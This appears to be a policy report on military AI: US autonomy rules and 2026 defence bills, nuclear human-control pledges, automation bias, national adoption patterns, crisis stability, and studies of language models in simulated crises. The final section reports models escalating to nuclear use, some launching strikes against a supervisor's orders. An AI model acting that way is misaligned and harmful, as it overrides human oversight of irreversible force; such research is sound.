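The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a rewrite of a 2012 directive, sets American policy on these questions. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's explanation that this does not require manual control, since a person could assess the area and decide to deploy a weapon that could then operate autonomously.

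New autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from a slightly different three before deployment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an "urgent military need". A law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason. The directive exempts some systems from the review, including supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Phalanx and Patriot can therefore keep their automatic modes.

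The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons slows them but doesn't forbid them. The 2023 rewrite lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The directive therefore doesn't adequately explain why the United States has so few autonomous attack weapons. A lack of doctrine, units and reliable software probably explains more.

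On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. The memorandum also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). As of early December, the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it.

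People also disagree about what the update should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensors to strike as a weapon system. That might bring targeting software such as Maven under the directive, even though a person approves each attack. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the present definitions instead of replacing them. The choice could matter more than the wording on human judgment, because software that only recommends targets has spread much faster than weapons that choose their own.

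### Human responsibility in the 2026 defence bills

Because the directive is only a policy, the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. In 2026, lawmakers proposed several ways to put human responsibility into law, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

The House version is fairly general. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and require procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and stops each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues consider the Senate version much more detailed.

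In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would regulate autonomous weapons. It would require commanders to hold "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and operators to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. Systems would also have to keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would write the existing reviews into law and create a database of failures and near misses. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

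The Senate text largely follows a bill by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly, also a Democrat. Kelly's provision would effectively override a looser directive if it became law, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. But it might leave a gap, because the Senate text does not say what happens to the waiver for urgent needs. Kelly voted against the whole bill, partly because of its cost.

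The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to POGO, an American watchdog group. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to start debate on its own version. The motion needed 60 votes but received 50, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-September the two chambers were about to negotiate a joint text, and on 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged them to include strong limits. There was no sign of a final law by early December, and negotiators could still weaken or drop any of these provisions.

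### Who may decide to use nuclear weapons

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the clearest case of one that governments deliberately keep for people. The technical obstacles to automating it are not large. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, it could not act without officers in a bunker. Governments keep people in the process because nobody could undo a mistaken launch.

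The table lists the main public statements. Some of them concern nuclear weapons only, and others concern military AI in general.

| Date | Who | What they said | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | People will keep control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Written policy |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
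| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision | Statement of policy in law |
| September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | The two countries will hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents | Written list of results |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI | Spoken account by a US official |

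In May 2024, American officials asked Russia and China to match the Western pledge. China partly did so in its agreement with Biden that November, but Russia has not made a comparable public pledge.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from the September summit, includes an agreement by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not mention human control of weapons.

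The broader claim comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by advanced AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

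Bessent's version, taken literally, would rule out the automatic mode on a Phalanx, and neither navy is likely to give up such a mode on its own ships. But "involved" could also mean only that a person switched the system on. The 2024 statement is narrower, but it is stronger evidence of a shared position because both governments put it in writing.

Most of these commitments allow AI in the steps before a launch decision, such as detecting an attack or choosing targets, though the 2022 pledge does cover actions that inform the decision. The Senate's 2026 bill would ban AI only from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. A president could therefore make every launch decision personally but base it on information from software.

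### Whether human approval is a real check

Requiring a person to approve a machine's recommendation helps only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Undue trust in a machine's advice is called automation bias. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and reported the results in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They registered their hypotheses in advance.

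The participants had to identify aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's. After answering, they could learn what an adviser thought and change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI program and how competent it was supposed to be. They also asked about each participant's knowledge and experience of AI.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust the program. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make some of them trust AI too much.

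The experiment is a limited guide to how officers in command posts would behave. Horowitz and Kahn assigned advisers at random but couldn't do the same with participants' background in AI, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain the curve. The participants were ordinary adults whose mistakes could not get anyone killed. They also gave their own answer before receiving advice. An officer using targeting software usually sees the recommendation first, which may make it harder to form an independent opinion.

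Real incidents suggest that independent information matters as much as knowledge of AI. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no second source. People can also misread accurate data. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.

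The number of human approvals doesn't measure how well people checked the targets. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors let 10 through, while those who catch 10 percent let 45 through, yet in both cases a person has approved every strike. At the pace of the first day in Iran, the share of errors caught could depend mainly on the number of reviewers.

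Commands could measure how well officers catch errors in the target lists they approve. Airport security services test their screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images and recording how many the screeners find. A headquarters could similarly put known errors into its target lists during exercises and count how many of those errors officers reject. The results would show at what speed officers stop catching errors, and whether slower software or more reviewers would fix the problem.

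## Why the pace differs between countries

Organizational fit helps predict which uses of AI a force will adopt first, but it does not explain why one country's forces adopt most uses sooner than another's. One view is that AI spreads quickly because companies sell it everywhere, so no country keeps a lead for long. Another is that only countries with many engineers and a strong civilian industry can use AI throughout their forces, and doing so takes decades.

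### General-purpose military transformations

Ding and Dafoe give the second answer in *Engines of power* (2023), which studies how general-purpose technologies change armed forces, a process they call general-purpose military transformation. A general-purpose technology improves many military activities a little instead of producing one decisive weapon. It also makes civilian factories more productive, so a country can build more weapons. Both effects take a long time, because each branch of a force has to develop suitable equipment, train people and change its procedures.

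A small group of specialists can introduce a single weapon, but to use electricity or AI across a whole force, a country needs skilled people and suppliers for hundreds of different jobs. Most of them work in the civilian economy. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect forces with close links to a strong civilian industry to gain the most. If the leading military powers have those links, the technology will reinforce their lead.

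### The electricity case

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of naval guns, rather than the terrible weapons that experts in the late nineteenth century expected. One magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", according to Ding and Dafoe's 2021 draft of *Engines of Power*.

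Armed forces took decades to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904. By 1914 the Royal Navy had what one history calls a "patchy global network". The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. Counting from Hertz's demonstration, the Royal Navy, an early adopter, took 26 years and the German air force, a late one, took 50. The second figure exaggerates the delay, since nobody had flown an aeroplane before 1903.

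Russia is Ding and Dafoe's main example of a force that was good at particular electrical techniques but could not electrify as a whole. Its electric sea mines were advanced enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. In 1904 its forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Yet when Russia invaded East Prussia in 1914, one of its two armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 prisoners at the Battle of Tannenberg.

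The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this by paying for research, training scientists and subsidizing manufacturers. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian factories could not make replacements. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910.

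Russia was also poorer than Britain, and its forces may have been worse at adopting anything new. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which had one main use and needed fewer kinds of specialist. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine built to lay mines. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarine sank eight ships in 1916 and 1917, while the British submarines there sank 15 merchant vessels. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification, which suggests that general backwardness was not the only reason it lagged.

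The comparison is useful but imperfect. Russian submarines relied on German engines, so they too suffered from a weak industrial base. Tannenberg is also a poor measure of electrification, because the Russian generals coordinated their armies badly in other ways. The comparison is also only a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge.

The American evidence also shows that industry doesn't fully explain the pace of adoption. The United States had a large electrical industry, and its navy could have used radio from 1899, but the navy took about 15 years to adopt it fully. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Industry seems to explain why Britain could electrify more of its forces than Russia, while organizational fit explains why captains accepted searchlights more readily than radio.

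### Whether followers can catch up

Horowitz reaches a different conclusion about who gains, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that if military AI stays close to its commercial versions, it could spread fast enough to narrow the gap between the United States and other countries. His later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, adds that just knowing someone else has solved a problem helps competitors solve it. He makes an exception for specialized military software, such as battle-management programs.

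Recent evidence supports part of this argument. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that military researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of American models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Such copying gives a follower some of a model's abilities without the cost of developing them. Scharre (2026) argues that affordable drones and AI are already letting smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight", and describes the conflict with Iran as America's first experience of this.

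The two theories disagree less than they seem to. Horowitz mostly explains how fast a capability becomes available, while Ding and Dafoe ask how much of a force can use it well. An army that has downloaded a language model has not adopted AI in any serious sense, just as owning one dynamo did not make an army electrified. Horowitz also accepts that some forces will use the same software better than others. The theories differ mainly on whether a lead in skills and industry will last.

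Several observations would help to settle it:

- If countries with small AI industries have most of their staffs and intelligence units using AI well within a few years of the United States, that would favour Horowitz.
- If followers copy individual tools quickly but fall further behind as the number of uses grows, Ding and Dafoe would have the better explanation. Russia in 1914 fits this pattern.
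- Losing foreign chips or models should hurt a country with a weak AI industry in many uses at once, if Ding and Dafoe are right. On Horowitz's account it should find substitutes fairly soon.
- Horowitz's exception would gain support if image recognition spread widely while battle-management software stayed with the one or two countries that developed it.

The third test is the most practical, because export controls and wars keep creating natural experiments. So far Russia has kept obtaining foreign processors for its drones despite sanctions, so its access to them has never failed completely, unlike its access to transformers in 1914.

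### Whether software shortens the delay

The present wave of AI began with advances in machine learning in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe say that its main military effects may not come until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable. Counting from 2012, the 26 and 50 years that radio took would end in 2038 and 2062. Ding and Dafoe also note some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did.

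Software reaches users faster than electrical machinery did. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil 54 days after ordering it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), and the portal became popular within months. Maven, a small project in 2017, reached every American combatant command in nine years, about a third of the time the Royal Navy took to build its patchy radio network. But Maven is a famous success chosen in hindsight, so it makes adoption look faster than it is for a typical project.

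American factories also adopted electric motors faster than they reorganized around them. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory power in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919, according to the 2021 draft. Replacing a steam engine with a motor saved little energy by itself. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, and the effect on productivity appeared only in the 1920s. An office that uses a language model to write the same reports is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept its old layout.

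AI may also speed up some of the slow work of adoption. It can write code that connects new tools to old databases, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory. But it cannot shorten the time a lieutenant needs to become an experienced general. The delay will therefore probably shrink most for uses that need little reorganization, which would widen their lead over uses that depend on new units and careers.

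### What China's forces want from AI

Official Chinese documents describe military modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization provides modern ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization connects them with networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. In the official English version of its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but admitted that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had not yet completed mechanization. A 2017 national plan had already called for AI to support command, war-gaming and equipment.

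Purchasing records give a more specific picture. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied requests to suppliers from a set of more than 9,000 that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Among other things, the PLA wanted:

- software to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data;
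- programs that identify submarines from sonar recordings or combine several sensors to track ships;
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles;
- translation of Ukrainian and English documents;
- a library for making fake videos, drawing on material in at least ten languages.

Many of the requests concerned American strengths, especially submarines and satellites. Others were ordinary, such as cameras for guarding bases. Deadlines of three to six months were common, much shorter than Replicator's 18 to 24 months. But most of the contracts were small and probably paid for experiments, so they do not show that China can deliver thousands of drones faster.

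A request also does not prove adoption. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the projects produced anything that worked or that units used. Their study excluded classified documents and most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, so the sample cannot show whether the PLA favours software over drones.

Contract awards are slightly better evidence, because they show that somebody agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations over the same two years. All but 338 of those organizations won only one award, which could mean healthy experimentation or many trials that led nowhere. State-owned firms and research institutions with long ties to the PLA still won the most work, despite the government's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to bring civilian companies into defence.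 Many requests exclude companies less than three years old.

These links matter for Ding and Dafoe's theory. China has a large civilian AI industry, so on their account it should be able to use AI widely if its forces can draw on that industry. The PLA does want commercial models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives that traces some of its requests:

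- In October 2024 it asked for models from the Chinese company Zhipu on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system, able to run two other Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen.
- A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a range where personnel practise cyberattacks.

Office work came first in these notices, which is consistent with the checklist, but three documents that American politicians chose are weak evidence. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

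Some American analysts already treat China as the faster adopter. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* says current American purchasing cannot match China's pace. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the rivalry as a contest over adoption more than technology, and in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* Horowitz worries that China may reach new capabilities later but adopt them faster. They may be right, but the public record shows that China buys quickly, not that its units regularly use what it buys. Repeat orders, maintenance contracts and training courses for ordinary units would be stronger evidence of regular use.

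### Party control, central command and inexperience

The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and political officers share authority with its commanders. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. These features could speed the adoption of some uses of AI and slow that of others. The table gives reasoned expectations, not findings.

| Use | What could speed it up in China | What could slow it down |
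|---|---|---|
| Office work | Capable domestic models and orders from the top | Secret, separate networks and political limits on what a model may write |
| Finding and tracking targets | A clear priority, American ships and submarines | Few wartime examples for testing the software |
| Guidance for cheap drones | The world's largest civilian drone industry | No recent war to produce experienced pilots or expose faults |
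| Units built around drones | Leaders who can create a new force by decree | Untested doctrine, and careers that depend on political trust |
| Battle-management software | Leaders who distrust their officers' judgment | Little combat data, and a party that wants a person to answer for decisions |

China's lack of combat experience matters less for some military uses of AI than for others. Horowitz thinks that decades of American wars should yield better training data for military software than China's huge records of its own population. But the PLA can record passing ships and submarines every day in peacetime. Battle-management software would have to predict how an American admiral would react to losing a carrier, and the PLA has no comparable way to learn that. Simulations can fill part of the gap if their designers understand the enemy.

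Central control makes it easy for China to change its military's formal structure. It created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare at the end of 2015 and abolished it in April 2024, dividing its work among new forces. An American administration would need years of negotiation with Congress and the services to do the same. But the force lasted only about eight years, which is too short for a junior officer to rise to the top of a new branch, so frequent reorganization could undo the careers Rosen considered essential. Xi Jinping has also removed many senior officers since 2023, which gives those who remain a reason to report that new systems work even if they don't.

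China might depart from the American pattern in its use of AI for command. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have carried complaints about the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust of officers gives the PLA a special interest in AI decision support. But the PLA's newspaper has long insisted that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) suspects the PLA may be unable to keep that promise.

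Battle-management software scored 2 on the checklist for the United States. It might score 3 for China, because China's official concepts of war already give AI a large role in command, although those concepts are not yet tested procedures. Office software still scores far higher. The PLA may therefore adopt AI for command earlier than the United States does, but it will probably adopt office tools first. This prediction would be wrong if most Chinese headquarters came to rely on battle-management software while their clerks worked without AI.

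### Russia and smaller forces

Russia today resembles the Russia of 1904 in some ways. It has produced effective AI-guided drones, but its civilian AI companies and researchers "barely register", according to a 2021 assessment that Ding and Dafoe cite. The Army War College credits Russian forces with adapting quickly in battle. If Ding and Dafoe's theory is right, Russia should keep succeeding in a few uses that the war makes urgent and progress much more slowly in the rest, such as logistics and staff work. There is too little public information about Russian offices and depots to test this.

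Smaller forces have different gaps, and they can fill some of them by buying existing systems. NATO's military command needed a targeting system, and in 2025 it bought a version of Maven from Palantir about six months after setting out its requirements. The purchase is some evidence against Horowitz's view that specialized military software will be hard for others to obtain, at least for American allies. But it also makes the buyer dependent on a foreign supplier, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how suddenly a disagreement can threaten a force's access to a model it relies on.

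France has more money than most European countries and has its own language-model company, Mistral. France set up a defence AI agency in 2024 and has arranged to run Mistral's models on computers under French control. This protects France if a foreign supplier cuts off access, but it has to pay for its own computing and may have to accept weaker models.

Singapore is rich but has few potential soldiers, and Horowitz expects such countries to welcome machines that replace labour. In 2022 Singapore created a Digital and Intelligence Service equal in rank to its army, navy and air force. This appears to reverse the expected order, because Singapore built the new organization before it had adopted much AI. However, the service mostly brought together existing intelligence and digital specialists, so it threatened fewer careers than a force of autonomous aircraft would.

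### The order of adoption across countries

| Force | In regular or growing use | In trials, limited use or preparation | What mainly sets the pace | Does the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Office and targeting software | Uncrewed wingmen, autonomous units | Purchasing rules and careers | Yes |
| Ukraine | Terminal guidance | Drones that choose their own targets | Survival and front-line demand | Yes for AI, though it formed piloted drone units very fast |
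| Russia | Terminal guidance | Drones that choose their own targets | War and foreign parts | Mostly, with attacks on fixed sites ahead of expectation |
| European NATO members | Document search in Germany, targeting software at NATO command | Software that flies fighters | Money and foreign suppliers | Probably |
| China | Unknown | Requests for nearly every use | Probably party priorities and secrecy | Cannot yet be tested |
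| Singapore | Unknown | A digital service already exists | Few soldiers, ample money | Cannot yet be tested |

Where there is enough evidence to judge, countries seem to adopt military uses of AI in a similar order but at very different speeds. Ukraine and Russia spread guidance modules within about two years, while the United States spent nine years on Maven. The similar order is not independent evidence from each country, because NATO bought an American product, Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones, and Chinese researchers train their systems on American models. Forces that imitate one another will tend to adopt things in the same order even if organizational fit has little effect. China would be the most valuable test, because its forces answer to a different kind of government and have different reasons to want AI. However, it publishes what it wants to buy and very little about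 what its units use.

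## What uneven adoption does to crisis stability

The best-documented armed forces adopted software for finding and ranking targets years before any comparable change in how they command. In a confrontation between two nuclear powers, adopting targeting tools first could affect crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to. Better targeting makes a first strike more tempting, while slow command and poor communication make a false alarm harder to correct. Whether the combination is dangerous depends mostly on which forces the new tools can find and how governments respond.

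### When striking first becomes attractive

The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits the American economist Thomas Schelling with the first long account of crisis stability. He analysed the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and developed it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). His example is a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

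Schelling assigned illustrative values to the outcomes for two countries. Peace is worth 1 to each, and a war that both start at the same time is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. The table shows the values for one of the countries.

| This country's choice | The other country attacks | The other country waits |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0 | 0.5 |
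| Wait | −0.5 | 1 |

If the chance that the other country attacks is p, striking is worth 0.5(1 − p) on average and waiting is worth (1 − p) − 0.5p. The two are equal when p is 50 percent, and striking is the better choice only when the chance of an attack is higher than that.

Striking becomes the better choice once p exceeds (1 − g) / (1 − g + L), where g is what an attacker gains by surprise and L is what a victim loses. The values below are invented to show the effect of better targeting.

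| Situation | g | L | Striking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling's example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| This country gets better at destroying its rival's forces | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| The rival gets better at destroying this country's forces | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Both get better | 0.8 | 2 | 9% |

When one country's targeting improves, both it and its rival become readier to strike, because it gains more from surprise and its rival loses more by waiting. One country passing its threshold for attacking is enough to start a war, since the other can see the attack coming and will want to strike first. Schelling concluded that a country could benefit from visibly limiting its own ability to surprise a rival.

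Schelling found that two governments' fear of each other doesn't keep growing if both know the basic risks and calculate coolly. If the risk is high enough to make one attack, both do; otherwise, both wait. Fear does keep growing if governments react to it by making their warning systems more sensitive. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and a false alarm can set off retaliation for an attack that never happened. The rival is therefore in more danger and has reason to make its own system more sensitive.

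Forces that can survive a first strike are the best protection against crisis instability. If both countries could retaliate after any attack, neither would gain much from a surprise attack, and their leaders could wait to find out whether a warning was real. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10 percent chance of surviving.

### The argument from uneven adoption

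The argument that uneven adoption of AI endangers crisis stability depends on four claims:

1. Armed forces use AI to improve sensing and targeting before they use it to improve command.
2. Command, diplomacy and communication between rivals change more slowly.
3. Better targeting threatens the forces that a state would need in order to retaliate.
4. Leaders who fear losing those forces may act before they can judge a warning.

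The political scientist James Johnson argued in 2023 that AI could leave leaders less time to decide and make it harder for rivals to signal their intentions (recounted in Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*).

Maven's spread supports the claim about targeting, but most of the evidence that the software works comes from fixed sites and vehicles that American aircraft could watch. A missile submarine at sea or a nuclear missile on a truck in a tunnel is much harder to find. China wants software that can identify submarines, but there is no public evidence that any navy can track all of a rival's missile submarines at once. A first strike meant to prevent retaliation would probably require that, because a few surviving submarines could still destroy many cities.

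The claim about command and diplomacy also looks broadly right. The Pentagon's plan to connect its forces has lagged behind its targeting tools, and the United States and China did not agree to create a channel for AI incidents until September 2026. But military staffs adopted language models within months. Command procedures may therefore stay the same while the briefing papers that pass through them change quickly.

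Better targeting threatens some retaliatory forces more than others. Airfields, ports and radar stations cannot move, so a country that expects to lose them on the first day of a war has a reason to use its aircraft and ships early. The speed of the opening American attack on Iran has probably strengthened that fear among planners in other countries. Nuclear forces are usually better hidden, but some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An attack meant to destroy conventional missiles could therefore look like the start of an attempt to disarm China completely.

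The last claim, that leaders would act before they could judge a warning, is the least certain. Targeting software shortens the hours or days of planning before a launch, but not the half hour or so an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Leaders would have as much time as before to judge a warning, but less reason to wait if they thought their forces would not survive. They could reduce the danger well before a crisis by sending more submarines to sea, moving launchers or building decoys. Some of those steps can look like preparations for an attack if a government waits until a crisis to take them. Riskier responses include adopting a policy of launching as soon as sensors report an attack, or allowing local officers to fire if they lose contact with the capital.

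The argument is most convincing for conventional forces and for countries with nuclear arsenals small enough that a rival might hope to find every weapon. It is much weaker for the United States and Russia, which both keep large numbers of warheads on submarines.

### Why a crisis might become calmer

Better intelligence could prevent some accidental wars. Software that distinguishes a missile launch from a satellite launch, or an exercise from a mobilization, should reduce false alarms. It would also let each government see that the other was not preparing an attack. Schelling admired President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal because weapons are less provocative when a rival can see that they are in reserve.

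But a government can use better warning software to reduce either false alarms or missed attacks. Suppose its current system misses 10 percent of attacks and raises two false alarms in a decade. With better software, it might still miss 10 percent but have only one false alarm, or miss 1 percent and have three. A frightened government might well prefer to miss fewer attacks. Schelling warned that some improvements in warning systems could increase false alarms in this way. An image that reassures a government by showing that a missile launcher is parked also shows where to hit it.

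Slow adoption of AI in command can also help. When a decision has to pass through several officers, each has a chance to notice that something is wrong. A headquarters that could plan and order a counterattack in minutes might lose that protection. But delay is reassuring only if the forces will survive it. If leaders believe that slow procedures would leave them unable to retaliate, they will be under pressure to delegate or automate the decision. A slow command system could therefore be safe for a country with hidden submarines but dangerous for one with exposed missiles.

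The loss of a drone may also be less provocative than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would probably have found that harder to say in public if a pilot had died, though a death would not have made war inevitable. President Kennedy also held back in 1962, after a Soviet missile killed an American U-2 pilot over Cuba.

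Drones probably make each incident safer, but it is unclear whether they make a long confrontation safer, because governments may take more chances when nobody is on board. If an incident with a drone were only a fifth as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, but drone incidents happened ten times as often, the total risk of escalation would double.

### Language models in simulated crises

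Language models have already reached military staffs, so researchers have begun to study how the models behave in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues started this work in 2024 with a simulation in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented countries and another model generated the consequences. Their summary, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Stanford HAI, 2024), reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones.

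Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 follow-up in which Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not remove the risk. Two studies from 2026 improved on the early designs, one by using long games in which models could bluff and the other by using many repeated questions about real countries.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same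 time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76 percent, one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time.

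GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero without a deadline to 75 percent with one. A safety test that gave it plenty of time would have missed this change. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side chose the more escalatory action, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A model that played to win therefore had good reason to escalate further than its opponent, so some of the apparent aggression may just be competent play. In some scenarios, players were also told that their opportunity might not come again.

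Payne also included accidents, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than the model chose, but no chance of becoming less severe. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident raised GPT-5.2's choice to the top level and once because Gemini chose it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticizes the accident rule but takes its title from this count. We can infer almost nothing about real wars from the ratio, because there were only three cases and accidents could only escalate.

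In the second study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the company with the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning contract. They varied the country that the model was advising and sometimes added a sentence or two about the danger. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

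In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 percent from Zhipu's GLM. Across the models, this combined share averaged 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. The gap may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

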